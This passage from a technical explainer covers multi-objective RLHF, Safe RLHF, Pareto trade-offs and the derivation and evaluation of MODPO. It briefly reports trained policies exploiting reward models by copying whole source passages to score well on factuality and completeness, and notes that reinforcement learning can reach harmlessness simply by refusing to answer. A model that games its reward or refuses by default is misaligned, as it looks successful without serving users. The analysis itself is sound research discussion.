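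Both designs make the rule visible, so people can criticise it and the developer can change it. But the developer still has to choose a rule, and a simulated population is only as accurate as the model's predictions about people it has little data on. Negotiated norms and social choice can also be combined. People could negotiate the principles and vote where negotiation fails, or, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest, the principles could be treated as voters that rank responses.

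### The case for one shared standard

If no rule satisfies everyone, a developer could build several models instead. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who disagree about where to eat. Splitting up spares the minority a restaurant they really dislike, but it may divide people unnecessarily. Some institutions can't split so easily. For example, a system that the US government uses for all its citizens has to follow one policy. Several AI systems with competing goals may also come into conflict.

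A shared standard can protect people whom a system would misjudge. If the college chatbot always writes C, a poorer student learns about the Pell Grant without revealing her income, even if she doesn't know she might qualify. A chatbot that guesses who is asking could mistake her for a richer student and leave the grant out. Halpern and colleagues also mention the concern that personalised models could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

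These arguments are strongest when a response concerns facts or could harm someone else. Wanting a comforting falsehood doesn't make it true, and when a user wants help hurting a neighbour, the neighbour also has an interest in the answer. The arguments are much weaker for tone or length, where one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a similar division, in which assistants adapt to their users within limits that protect everyone else.

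A shared standard can also allow a response to include more than one view. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a small set of answers that together represent the population and presenting them as a list. The college chatbot could describe campus life and then explain financial aid for anyone who needs it. This makes responses longer, and it doesn't help when people want the model to take opposite actions, such as refusing a request and complying with it.

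## Separating feedback into objectives and weighting them

Averages and voting rules combine the preferences of different people. Multi-objective RLHF combines criteria, or objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

### One training run per set of weights

Zhou and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Annotators answer a separate question for each objective, which produces one dataset per objective, and the developer fits a reward model to each dataset. The developer then picks a weight vector $w$, which gives each objective a share, with the shares adding up to one. Training maximises the weighted sum of the rewards, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model:

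$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Researchers call this way of turning several rewards into one linear scalarisation. The sum is an ordinary reward, so the rest of RLHF works as before, and the best policy has the same form:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

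Each training run produces a model for one set of weights. Repeating the training with other weights gives a range of models that approximates the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where improving one objective worsens another.

The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of objectives. If the weights move in steps of 0.1, covering every weighting takes 11 models for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports experiments in which training a model for each weighting took about ten times as much computing as training one steerable model. Zhou and colleagues reduced the computing needed for each run by using a loss that avoids reinforcement learning.

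### A worked pair

Suppose a chatbot has two possible responses to a prompt. Response 1 is 1 point more helpful than response 2 but 2 points less harmless. The starting model writes each of them half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness has weight $1-w$, response 1's weighted score minus response 2's is $w - 2(1-w) = 3w - 2$, and the best policy writes response 1 with probability $\sigma\big((3w-2)/0.5\big)$.

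The table scores response 1 at 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and response 2 at 0 and 2.

| Helpfulness weight | Response 1's lead | Probability of response 1 | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2% | 0.02 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 27% | 0.27 | 1.46 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 69% | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.88 | 0.24 |

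Equal weights favour response 2 because the gap in harmlessness is twice the gap in helpfulness. The policy switches to response 1 when the weight on helpfulness reaches two thirds, where one point of helpfulness counts as much as two points of harmlessness. The KL penalty makes the change gradual. With $\beta = 0.1$, response 1's probability would rise from under 1% at a helpfulness weight of 0.5 to 98% at 0.8.

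### Fine-grained RLHF and rubrics

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave an early example. They trained a small language model to write paragraph-length answers based on supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, unsupported facts and missing information. The researchers fitted a reward model to each kind of error and gave relevance a weight of 0.3, factuality 0.5 and completeness 0.3. (These add up to 1.1, but only their relative sizes affect the balance between objectives.)

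Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2, with the other weights unchanged, made answers 46% longer. By the reward models' scores, the share of factually correct sentences rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, while the share of relevant phrases fell from 63.7% to 42.5%. Removing the factuality reward produced a model that answered directly, ignored the passages it was given and made things up.

Annotators preferred the fine-grained model's answer 30.5% of the time and the answer of a model trained on overall preferences 24.5% of the time, with ties in the rest. This modest gain may not come from separating the objectives, because the fine-grained model also received rewards for individual sentences and phrases instead of one score at the end. The effect is clearer in the reward models, where the completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly and the overall preference model predicted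 57.2%.

Developers have since moved towards rubrics, written lists of criteria that a language model or an automatic check scores. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes some rubrics written for a whole system and others for a single prompt. For a question about paying for college, one criterion might be whether the response mentions the Pell Grant. Many of these systems still combine the scores in a weighted sum, so the same mathematics applies.

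Using an AI judge saves annotators' time but brings in the judge's own standards. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a model on medical and scientific rubrics with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. Averaging the judges did no better than using the best one. Their improved method gives confident judges more weight and discards responses on which the judges strongly disagree. Discarding these responses makes sense when a judge is wrong, but on a contested criterion it may remove the cases where people's views differ.

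### Putting rewards on comparable scales

A weight of 0.8 means little if the rewards have different scales. Fitted rewards tend to be larger for objectives that annotators judge more consistently. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the scale of their own reward models was one-fifth that of a published one, so they multiplied their scores by five. If the harmlessness rewards in the worked pair were five times as large, a helpfulness weight of 0.8 would give response 1 a probability of 8% instead of 69%, and response 1 would be the more likely choice only at weights above 0.91.

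Dividing each reward by its standard deviation is no more neutral than rescaling people's utilities. If nearly all responses are harmless, the division makes tiny differences in harmlessness count as much as large differences in helpfulness.

The order of rescaling and adding the rewards also matters. For each group of responses to a prompt, GRPO subtracts the average total reward and divides by the spread of the totals. If one response meets one criterion and another meets none, their totals are 1 and 0, which GRPO converts to +1 and −1. If the better response met two criteria, the totals would be 2 and 0, but the converted scores would still be +1 and −1. *GDPO* (2026) proposes rescaling each reward separately before adding them, which preserves the difference between meeting one criterion and meeting two. The developer then has to apply the weights after rescaling, since dividing by the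 spread would cancel them.

Even when objectives are on comparable scales, a fixed weight doesn't give an objective a fixed influence. *SAW* (2026) describes a run with equal weights in which the reward for correct answers soon levelled off while the reward for correct formatting kept changing. It proposes adjusting the weights during training. This may use the training time better, but the final model then no longer corresponds to weights that somebody chose in advance.

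### Objectives that overlap

Using two objectives that measure nearly the same thing counts it twice. Suppose the developer in the worked pair adds completeness as a third objective, on which response 1 scores 1 point higher, and gives each objective a third of the weight. Response 1's probability rises from 27% to 50%, even if completeness measures almost the same thing as helpfulness.

Rewards often overlap in practice. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained coding models on seven rewards, including whether a program compiles, runs and passes its tests. A program must compile to run and must run to pass its tests, so these rewards rise together. The paper kept the weighted sum but changed how GRPO scales it, using the correlations between rewards so that one reward with large values can't determine the size of every update. Its 7-billion-parameter model solved 55 of 228 test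 problems, compared with 36 under ordinary GRPO.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to combine criteria that are all signs of a single quality. It uses a statistical model from exam scoring, which estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers instead of adding up the points. On medical, scientific and general rubrics, this method scored 1.7 points higher than GRPO. It wouldn't suit helpfulness and harmlessness, since a response can be more helpful because it is less harmless.

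### A limit in place of a weight

With a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

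Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful responses score above zero and harmless ones below. With $R$ for the helpfulness reward and $C$ for the cost, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. In practice, the algorithm maximises $R - \lambda C$. It raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the average cost is too high and lowers it once the policy meets the limit.

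Suppose the first response in the worked pair has a cost of +1 and the second has a cost of −1, with $d = 0$. A policy trained on helpfulness alone would write the first response 88% of the time, for an average cost of 0.76. The multiplier therefore rises to 0.5, where the policy writes each response half the time. A helpfulness weight of two thirds gives the same policy.

The policy meets the limit even though half its responses are harmful, because the limit applies only to the average. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to meet the limit, but this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Setting $d = 0.8$ would cut response 1's share to 10%.

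The researchers applied Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, an open model, in three rounds. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The researchers added new adversarial prompts between rounds, so the improvement didn't come only from the limit on harm. In a separate test judged by GPT-4, Safe RLHF did better than training with seven different fixed weights on harm, ranging from 0.01 to 100.

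Once $\lambda$ settles, a fixed weight of the same size has the same best policy, so this comparison doesn't show that limits can achieve trade-offs that weights can't. More likely, adjusting the weight made training itself work better, or the seven values tried didn't include the best one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. Later work provides some guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms converge. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also requires every policy run during training to meet the limits, including the variants the algorithm tries out to collect feedback.

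### Whether weighted sums miss trade-offs

Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, repeat a common objection, that fixed weights can't reach balanced solutions where the front curves inwards. Suppose three responses have these scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0 | 1 |

Neither X nor Z beats Y on both objectives, but no choice of weights gives Y the highest score. Y's weighted score is always 0.4, while at least one of X and Z always scores 0.5 or more.

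But a language model can randomise. A policy that writes X half the time and Z half the time averages 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than Y, so Y isn't on the front. Zhong and colleagues use this idea to prove that weights can reach the whole front. If a policy follows one of two others with some probability and the second the rest of the time, its average rewards lie on the straight line between theirs. The attainable averages therefore form a convex set (one without dents). Through any point on the edge of a convex set, we can draw a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two objectives) that leaves the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives weights for which the point is optimal. The proof still holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty for a mixture of two policies is never more than the average of their penalties.

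Conversely, as Lee and colleagues note, if all the weights are positive, any policy that is best for those weights lies on the Pareto front. If an objective has zero weight, the best policy may perform poorly on it even where it could be improved without making any other objective worse.

Ties make some trade-offs hard to select. Without a KL penalty, a weight of two thirds in the worked pair makes every mixture of the two responses equally good. At any other weight, the policy always writes whichever response has the higher weighted score. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation because it gives more control. This method minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best possible score on each objective. Zhong and colleagues found it less suitable for RLHF, where the best possible score is hard to determine. A KL penalty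 also breaks the ties, so the worked pair's policy changes smoothly with the weight.

The objection does hold for a policy that can't randomise, such as a chatbot set to give only its most likely response. Y is then on the front again, but no choice of weights selects it.

Weighting objectives can also fail to find balanced solutions when a model has too little capacity. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) trained linear networks with a single hidden unit on three robot-arm prediction tasks. They tried 100,000 random weightings, and the results clustered around solutions that favoured one or two tasks. Two specialised algorithms found more balanced solutions. The researchers also proved that choosing randomly between trained networks removes the problem. Large language models are far more flexible than these networks, so we can't infer from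 the experiment how often weights fail for chatbots.

Other evidence suggests that the practical loss is small. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) argues that specialised methods don't improve on carefully tuned weights. Vári-Kakas and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the weights during training, beat equal weights by less than 1 percentage point on each of four objectives with a 2.6-billion-parameter model. They didn't compare it with other fixed weights, which might have performed just as well.

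A more serious problem arises when a person's satisfaction isn't a weighted sum. Someone may need every response to be both reasonably helpful and reasonably harmless, and so value each response at the lower of its two scores. Y is then worth 0.4 to them, while X, Z and any random mixture of the two are worth nothing. If the starting model writes each response a third of the time, training on any weighted sum makes Y less likely. The developer would have to train on a different reward, such as the lower of the two scores.

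### What weights can't represent

Separating feedback into objectives divides it by criterion rather than by person. This handles disagreement between people only if they agree on how each response scores on each objective but weight the objectives differently.

Even then, one model may suit nobody. Zhong and colleagues show that, under this assumption, maximising the crowd's average reward is the same as training on its average weights. Suppose half the crowd gives helpfulness a weight of 0.5 and the other half 0.9. The average is 0.7, so in the worked pair the policy writes response 1 in 55% of cases, although one half would want 27% and the other 80%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that, with a weak enough KL penalty, a policy trained on one set of weights is suboptimal for anyone whose weights put a different response first. Training several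 models helps these people if each person gets the right model.

Weights don't help the college chatbot in the same way, because its students disagree within a single objective. All three responses are harmless, so if choices are decisive, A still ranks first under any weighting that gives helpfulness some weight. The developer could add "explains financial aid" as a separate objective, which would turn the students' disagreement into a question of weights. But the developer would have to know beforehand what the students disagree about.

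Somebody must still choose the weights. Wu and colleagues set theirs by hand, and a developer who uses a limit like the one in Safe RLHF must choose a threshold instead. A developer could also ask people which weights they want. With two objectives, taking the median answer instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate. But if the poorer students are a fifth of the people asked and the richer students all want the same weight, the median is that weight.

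## The multi-objective direct preference optimisation of Zhou et al.

Multi-objective RLHF needs a new reinforcement-learning run for every set of weights. Zhou and colleagues designed multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO) to produce the same policies without reinforcement learning. They released it in 2023 and published the final version in 2024. MODPO extends DPO, which trains a policy on comparisons by treating the policy's own log-ratios as the reward.

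Ordinary DPO can't train on a weighted sum of objectives without comparisons that use the same weights. To give helpfulness 70% of the weight and harmlessness 30%, it would need annotators to choose between responses using exactly that mixture, but in practice they judge the two separately. MODPO instead works out what a policy trained on the mixture implies about helpfulness alone, which can then be tested against the helpfulness comparisons.

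### Deriving the loss

Let $r_1$ be the reward for helpfulness, with weight $w$, and $r_2$ the reward for harmlessness, with weight $1-w$. Their weighted sum is an ordinary reward, so it has the same link to its best policy $\pi_w$ as any other reward in DPO:

$$w\,r_1(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_2(x,y) = \beta\, g_w(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $g_w(y)$ is the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_w(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Solving for the helpfulness reward gives

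$$r_1(x,y) = \frac{1}{w}\Big[\beta\, g_w(y) + \beta \log Z(x) - (1-w)\,r_2(x,y)\Big]$$

Anyone who knows the harmlessness reward and the best policy for the mixture can therefore recover the helpfulness reward, apart from the term that depends on the prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model says that annotators who compare two responses for helpfulness prefer $y_1$ with probability $\sigma\big(r_1(x,y_1) - r_1(x,y_2)\big)$. After substitution, the term $\beta \log Z(x)/w$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

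$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w}\Big[\beta\,\big(g_w(y_1) - g_w(y_2)\big) - (1-w)\big(r_2(x,y_1) - r_2(x,y_2)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

Two things in this formula are still unknown. MODPO replaces the best policy with the policy in training, whose log-ratio is $g$, and the true harmlessness reward with a fitted reward model $\hat r_2$. Training then makes the recorded helpfulness choices as probable as possible:

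$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{w}\Big[\beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big) - (1-w)\big(\hat r_2(x,y_w) - \hat r_2(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

As before, $y_w$ is the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one; the subscript is unrelated to the weight $w$. At $w = 1$ the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. At other weights it also includes a margin and a factor of $1/w$. Subtracting the margin accounts for the share of the policy's log-ratios that comes from harmlessness. The remainder reflects only a fraction $w$ of the helpfulness reward, so the factor $1/w$ restores it to full size before the comparison with annotators' choices.

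With more objectives, the developer picks one that has comparisons, divides by its weight, and puts the weighted rewards for all the others in the margin.

Zhou and colleagues proved that subtracting a margin doesn't limit which helpfulness rewards the policy can represent. For any reward and any margin, some policy makes the bracketed expression equal to that reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. With unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to take any form, MODPO therefore reaches the same optimum as multi-objective RLHF.

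### Checking the loss on one pair

In the earlier example, response 1 is 1 point more helpful but 2 points less harmless than response 2. Here $\beta = 0.5$ and the starting model writes each response half the time. Annotators who judge only helpfulness prefer response 1 with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73%.

Suppose the two objectives have equal weight. Before training, the policy equals the starting model and all its log-ratios are zero, so only the margin term remains. This term is $-0.5 \times (-2) = 1$, and the factor $1/w$ doubles it to 2. The formula therefore predicts that annotators prefer response 1 with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. This is too high, so training makes response 1 less likely, even though most annotators find it more helpful.

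Write $\Delta g$ for response 1's log-ratio minus response 2's. The loss is lowest when the prediction falls to 73%, which requires

$$\frac{1}{0.5}\big[0.5\,\Delta g + 1\big] = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta g = -1$$

The average loss drops from 0.665 to 0.582 in the process. Multi-objective RLHF also gives $-1$, which is its weighted reward gap of $-0.5$ divided by $\beta$.

| Helpfulness weight | Predicted preference for response 1 before training | Best $\Delta g$ | Response 1's final probability |
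|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 88% | −1 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 99.97% | −2.8 | 6% |
| 0.01 | Almost exactly 100% | −3.94 | 2% |

At every weight, training moves the prediction in the second column to 73%.

This check assumes that many annotators judged the pair and 73% of them chose response 1, but most datasets record only one judgment per pair. If that judgment favours response 1, the loss on the pair keeps falling as response 1 becomes more likely, whatever the weight. DPO has the same weakness. Only early stopping and the other pairs, which share the model's parameters, keep the policy near the intended trade-off.

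### When the weight nears zero

As the helpfulness weight shrinks, the best $\Delta g$ approaches −4, which is the right answer for harmlessness alone, but the loss becomes very steep around the best value. At a weight of 1, a $\Delta g$ that is 0.1 too high raises the predicted preference from 73% to 74%. At a weight of 0.01, the same error raises it to 99.8%, because the formula multiplies the error by 100.

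The helpfulness labels also lose almost all their influence. If annotators had split evenly between the responses, the best $\Delta g$ would be 2 lower at a weight of 1, but only 0.02 lower at a weight of 0.01. Training at such a small weight amounts to an awkward way of copying the harmlessness reward model into the policy.

The formula divides by zero when the weight is zero. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues avoided this by using DPO to train a language model on the harmlessness comparisons. They used the model's log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, as the harmlessness rewards for the margin, and the model itself as the policy for zero weight on helpfulness. Their other main experiment used no weight below 0.1.

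### Two stages of training

In the first stage, the developer fits a reward model to each objective that will go into the margin, or downloads an existing one. In the second stage, the developer picks a set of weights and trains a policy with the MODPO loss on the remaining objective's comparisons. The developer repeats only the second stage for other weights, so each additional policy takes about as much compute as a DPO run. The code differs from DPO's by two lines, one that computes the margin and one that subtracts it and divides by the weight.

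Annotators don't have to judge the same responses for every objective, since a harmlessness reward model can score the pairs that other annotators compared for helpfulness. Its scores may be less accurate if those responses differ a lot from the ones it learned from. Zhou and colleagues varied which objective supplied the margin and whether that objective's reward model was a language model trained with DPO or a scoring layer on top of the starting model. The three combinations they tried performed similarly.

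Some objectives come as scores and not as comparisons, for example when a program counts the unsupported statements in an answer. If every objective is like this, the second stage has no comparisons to train on. Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by taking pairs of responses from the starting model and labelling one of each pair as preferred at random. Random labels favour no response, so they correspond to a reward that depends only on the prompt, and such a reward has no effect on the best policy. All the real objectives then go into the margin. With $R$ for their weighted sum, the loss is

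$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big) - \big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

In the example with equal weights, $R$ is 0.5 lower for response 1. The labels split evenly, so the loss is lowest when the prediction is 50%. This requires $0.5\,\Delta g + 0.5 = 0$, so $\Delta g$ is again −1. The formula no longer divides by an objective's weight, so weights near zero cause no problems. The same technique can train a policy on a single reward of any kind. Zhou and colleagues point out that it then closely resembles methods that fit the policy's log-ratios directly to differences in reward.

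### The safety experiments

Zhou and colleagues first tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts that try to provoke harmful answers. Its annotators had judged each pair of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting model was a version of Alpaca-7B, which had also written the answers. The researchers trained policies with helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and compared them with four alternatives:

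- Multi-objective RLHF used reinforcement learning on the same weighted sums.
- Best-of-n left the starting model unchanged, sampled 64 or 128 responses to each prompt and returned the one with the highest weighted reward.
- "DPO soups" trained one DPO model on each objective and averaged their parameters.
- DPO loss weighting trained on both sets of comparisons at once and took a weighted sum of the two DPO losses.

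Loss weighting looks much like MODPO but leads to a different policy. In the example, 73% of annotators prefer response 1 for helpfulness and 12% prefer it for harmlessness. With equal weights, loss weighting fits the average of these win rates, 42.5%, and the policy produces response 1 in 35% of cases, compared with 27% under MODPO. Loss weighting averages the annotators' choices, whereas MODPO adds rewards, so loss weighting has the same flaw as pooling comparisons from people who disagree.

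For the first test, the researchers used two published reward models to relabel all the pairs and later to score the trained policies, so they knew exactly which rewards lay behind the labels. With $\beta$ at both 0.1 and 0.5, MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF and consistently better than those of DPO soups and loss weighting. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy for reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing to answer. At $\beta = 0.5$, MODPO's advantage over RLHF was clearer, but its policies also moved a little further from the starting model.

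The second test used the original human labels, with $\beta$ at 0.1. GPT-4 judged whether each policy's answers were less harmful than the starting model's. GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, because GPT-4's content policy did not allow it to rate the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests. MODPO again produced a better front than multi-objective RLHF.

These results are good evidence that MODPO can replace reinforcement learning on this task, but weaker evidence about how reliably it does so. The researchers evaluated each model ten times per pass through the data and plotted only the results on a front, so the plots show the best checkpoints of every method. A developer who trains once and keeps the last checkpoint might do worse.

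### The question-answering experiments

The other experiments used QA-Feedback, the question-answering data that Wu and colleagues collected for fine-grained RLHF. Zhou and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and combined annotators' overall preferences with one other objective at a time, either relevance, factuality or completeness. They weighted the overall preferences at 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Wu and colleagues had already published reward models for the other three objectives, so Zhou and colleagues could skip MODPO's first stage.

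MODPO did better than multi-objective RLHF in all three combinations, with policies about equally far from the starting model. The same reward models supplied the training signal and the final scores, so the scores are a poor guide to what readers would think of the answers. Sharing the reward models should also have favoured RLHF, which optimised those scores directly, so its lower scores suggest that the reinforcement learning worked badly. Zhou and colleagues partly explain this by noting that the relevance and factuality models give +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, and that mixing these rewards with a continuous score may make the updates noisier. This doesn't explain why RLHF also did worse with completeness, where the reward is continuous.

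A method that is better at optimising the weighted reward is also better at exploiting the reward's flaws. When factuality or completeness had most of the weight, for example, the model sometimes copied whole passages from the source, which is an unhelpful way to avoid both invented facts and missing information.

Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment with three objectives. They first combined relevance, factuality and completeness, using random labels because none of these came from overall preferences. Copying improves both factuality and completeness, so they worried that they were really testing only two objectives. They then replaced completeness with overall preference. MODPO outperformed RLHF in both versions, and by a large margin in the second.

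### What each model costs

Training one language model with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours in the safety experiments, compared with 13.8 for multi-objective RLHF. In the question-answering experiments, it took 9.4 GPU hours, compared with 34.0. MODPO is faster because it trains on existing responses, while reinforcement learning has to generate new ones and train a second model to estimate future reward.

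MODPO saves training time on each model but doesn't reduce the number of models needed. At the safety experiments' rates, the 11 models needed to cover two objectives in steps of 0.1 would take 44 hours instead of 152. For five objectives, the 1,001 models would take about 4,000 hours instead of 13,800. MODPO looks very practical for a developer who knows which weights to use, since they need only one model. It is much less attractive for a service whose users can choose any weights.

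### Whose preferences the weights represent

Zhou and colleagues write about "diverse preferences" and models for different groups, but they used weight vectors to stand in for people and studied no actual groups. No one told them which weights they wanted or whether the resulting model suited them. The experiments show that changing a weight moves a model along a front. This is necessary for serving different people, but it doesn't establish that the front contains what they want.

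The paper also doesn't use the word "intention". If a person's intention means their own reward function, MODPO can serve it only if that function is a weighted sum of the chosen objectives. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not combine in this way.

MODPO also fits the helpfulness comparisons as though all annotators shared one helpfulness reward. Like other methods that weight objectives, it therefore can't resolve the college students' disagreement.

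The researchers list other limits. They relied on AI judges and reward models for every evaluation, used at most three objectives, and didn't test multi-turn conversations or mathematical reasoning. Their models were also far weaker than today's. The derivation doesn't depend on a model's size, but how closely training approaches the ideal policy might.

### Later tests of MODPO

In the most informative later test, *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) ran MODPO on seven pairs of objectives, always using helpfulness for the comparisons and another quality for the margin. Human annotators had scored the responses in one dataset, HelpSteer, and GPT-4 had scored those in the other, UltraFeedback. The reward model ArmoRM then scored each trained policy's answers to 400 prompts.

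Before training, Tsoi and Dönmez measured how often the two objectives favoured different responses and how closely the objectives' scores correlated across the starting model's answers. They wanted to know whether these figures could predict when one policy would improve on both objectives. They tested verbosity in both directions, since reversing the sign of the margin rewards short answers instead of long ones.

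| Dataset | Second objective | Pairs in conflict | Correlation | Helpfulness weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 3% | 0.98 | All |
| | Coherence | 7% | 0.91 | All |
| | Complexity | 20% | 0.10 | Two of five |
| | Longer answers | 23% | −0.16 | Only 0.9 |
| | Shorter answers | 77% | 0.16 | None |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 16% | 0.88 | None |
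| | Honesty | 18% | 0.85 | None |
| | Truthfulness | 19% | 0.81 | None |

On HelpSteer the results mostly follow the predictions. Helpfulness and brevity conflict in most pairs, and the weight controls a clear trade-off between them. Helpfulness and correctness rarely conflict, and even a policy with 10% of the weight on helpfulness improved on both. A developer with objectives like these could train one model instead of one for each weighting. But the correlation of 0.98 also suggests that ArmoRM hardly distinguishes helpfulness from correctness, so the two improvements may be mostly the same improvement measured twice.

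On UltraFeedback, the second objective got worse at every weight, although the objectives had appeared compatible in the measurements. The policies had become extremely wordy, with some averaging about 970 words per answer and repeating at least one four-token sequence in over 95% of their answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same policies with a penalty on repetition, the answers shrank by more than half and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The penalty hardly changed the HelpSteer scores.

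Part of the apparent conflict therefore came from how the policies generated text. Because the same reward model scored both sets of answers, the experiment can't show whether the answers really improved or the reward model simply penalises repetition. The practical lesson for developers is to check length and repetition before concluding that two objectives conflict.

Tsoi and Dönmez also repeated the safety experiment with Alpaca-7B. As in the original work, models trained with a higher helpfulness weight had higher average helpfulness scores and worse harmlessness. This supports the claim that the weight influences the model's behaviour, though they trained only one model at each weight and again used reward models as judges.

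Comparisons with newer methods are less informative. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes the weights on the objectives as part of its prompt. They compared methods by hypervolume, the area of score combinations that at least one policy in a set matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. On HH-RLHF, their method scored 10.22 and MODPO scored 3.745, both using the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

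But He and colleagues trained MODPO only at equal weights, citing its cost, and hypervolume is usually higher for a range of policies than for a single one. Suppose three policies score (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) on two objectives, with the reference point at zero. Together they have a hypervolume of 6, while the middle policy alone has 4, even though it is just as good a compromise. The comparison confirms that one MODPO model can't serve many trade-offs, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show that MODPO's trade-offs are worse.

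He and colleagues also object that MODPO doesn't consider Pareto optimality during training. In theory this is unnecessary, because any policy that is best for a set of positive weights is already on the Pareto front. The objection can therefore only be about how far real training falls short of finding the best policy.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports less favourable results for MODPO in a comparison of several methods on Mistral-7B, another open model. MODPO scored 0.41 for helpfulness and 0.39 for harmlessness. One version of MOPO, the work's own method, scored 0.44 and 0.45, and another scored 0.45 and 0.47. PARM, which uses a reward model to steer the text during generation, scored 0.48 and 0.47. MODPO scored lower than these methods on both objectives, so the difference isn't just a matter of how each method trades one objective against the other.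 However, the reported uncertainties are mostly 0.03 to 0.05, so the gaps in helpfulness between MODPO and MOPO could be chance. The gaps in harmlessness are more convincing.

*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) presents a method that changes a model's internal activity as it writes, without further training. On BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, it matched or beat MODPO on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with much less compute. MODPO was again limited to a single adaptation of the model's parameters, so this test doesn't compare full fronts either.

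### Other algorithms with the same name

Several papers use the name MODPO, or a very similar one, for other algorithms. Anyone who collects results from these papers' tables can easily mistake them for results of Zhou and colleagues' method.

In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to rewrite another model's answers. Their results table has a row labelled MODPO, with an average win rate of 69.0% on HH-RLHF. The 7-billion-parameter MetaAligner reached 80.8% and used 243 GPU hours, compared with 406 for the method labelled MODPO. But according to the paper's text and appendix, the MODPO row comes from controllable DPO, an algorithm by Guo and colleagues.

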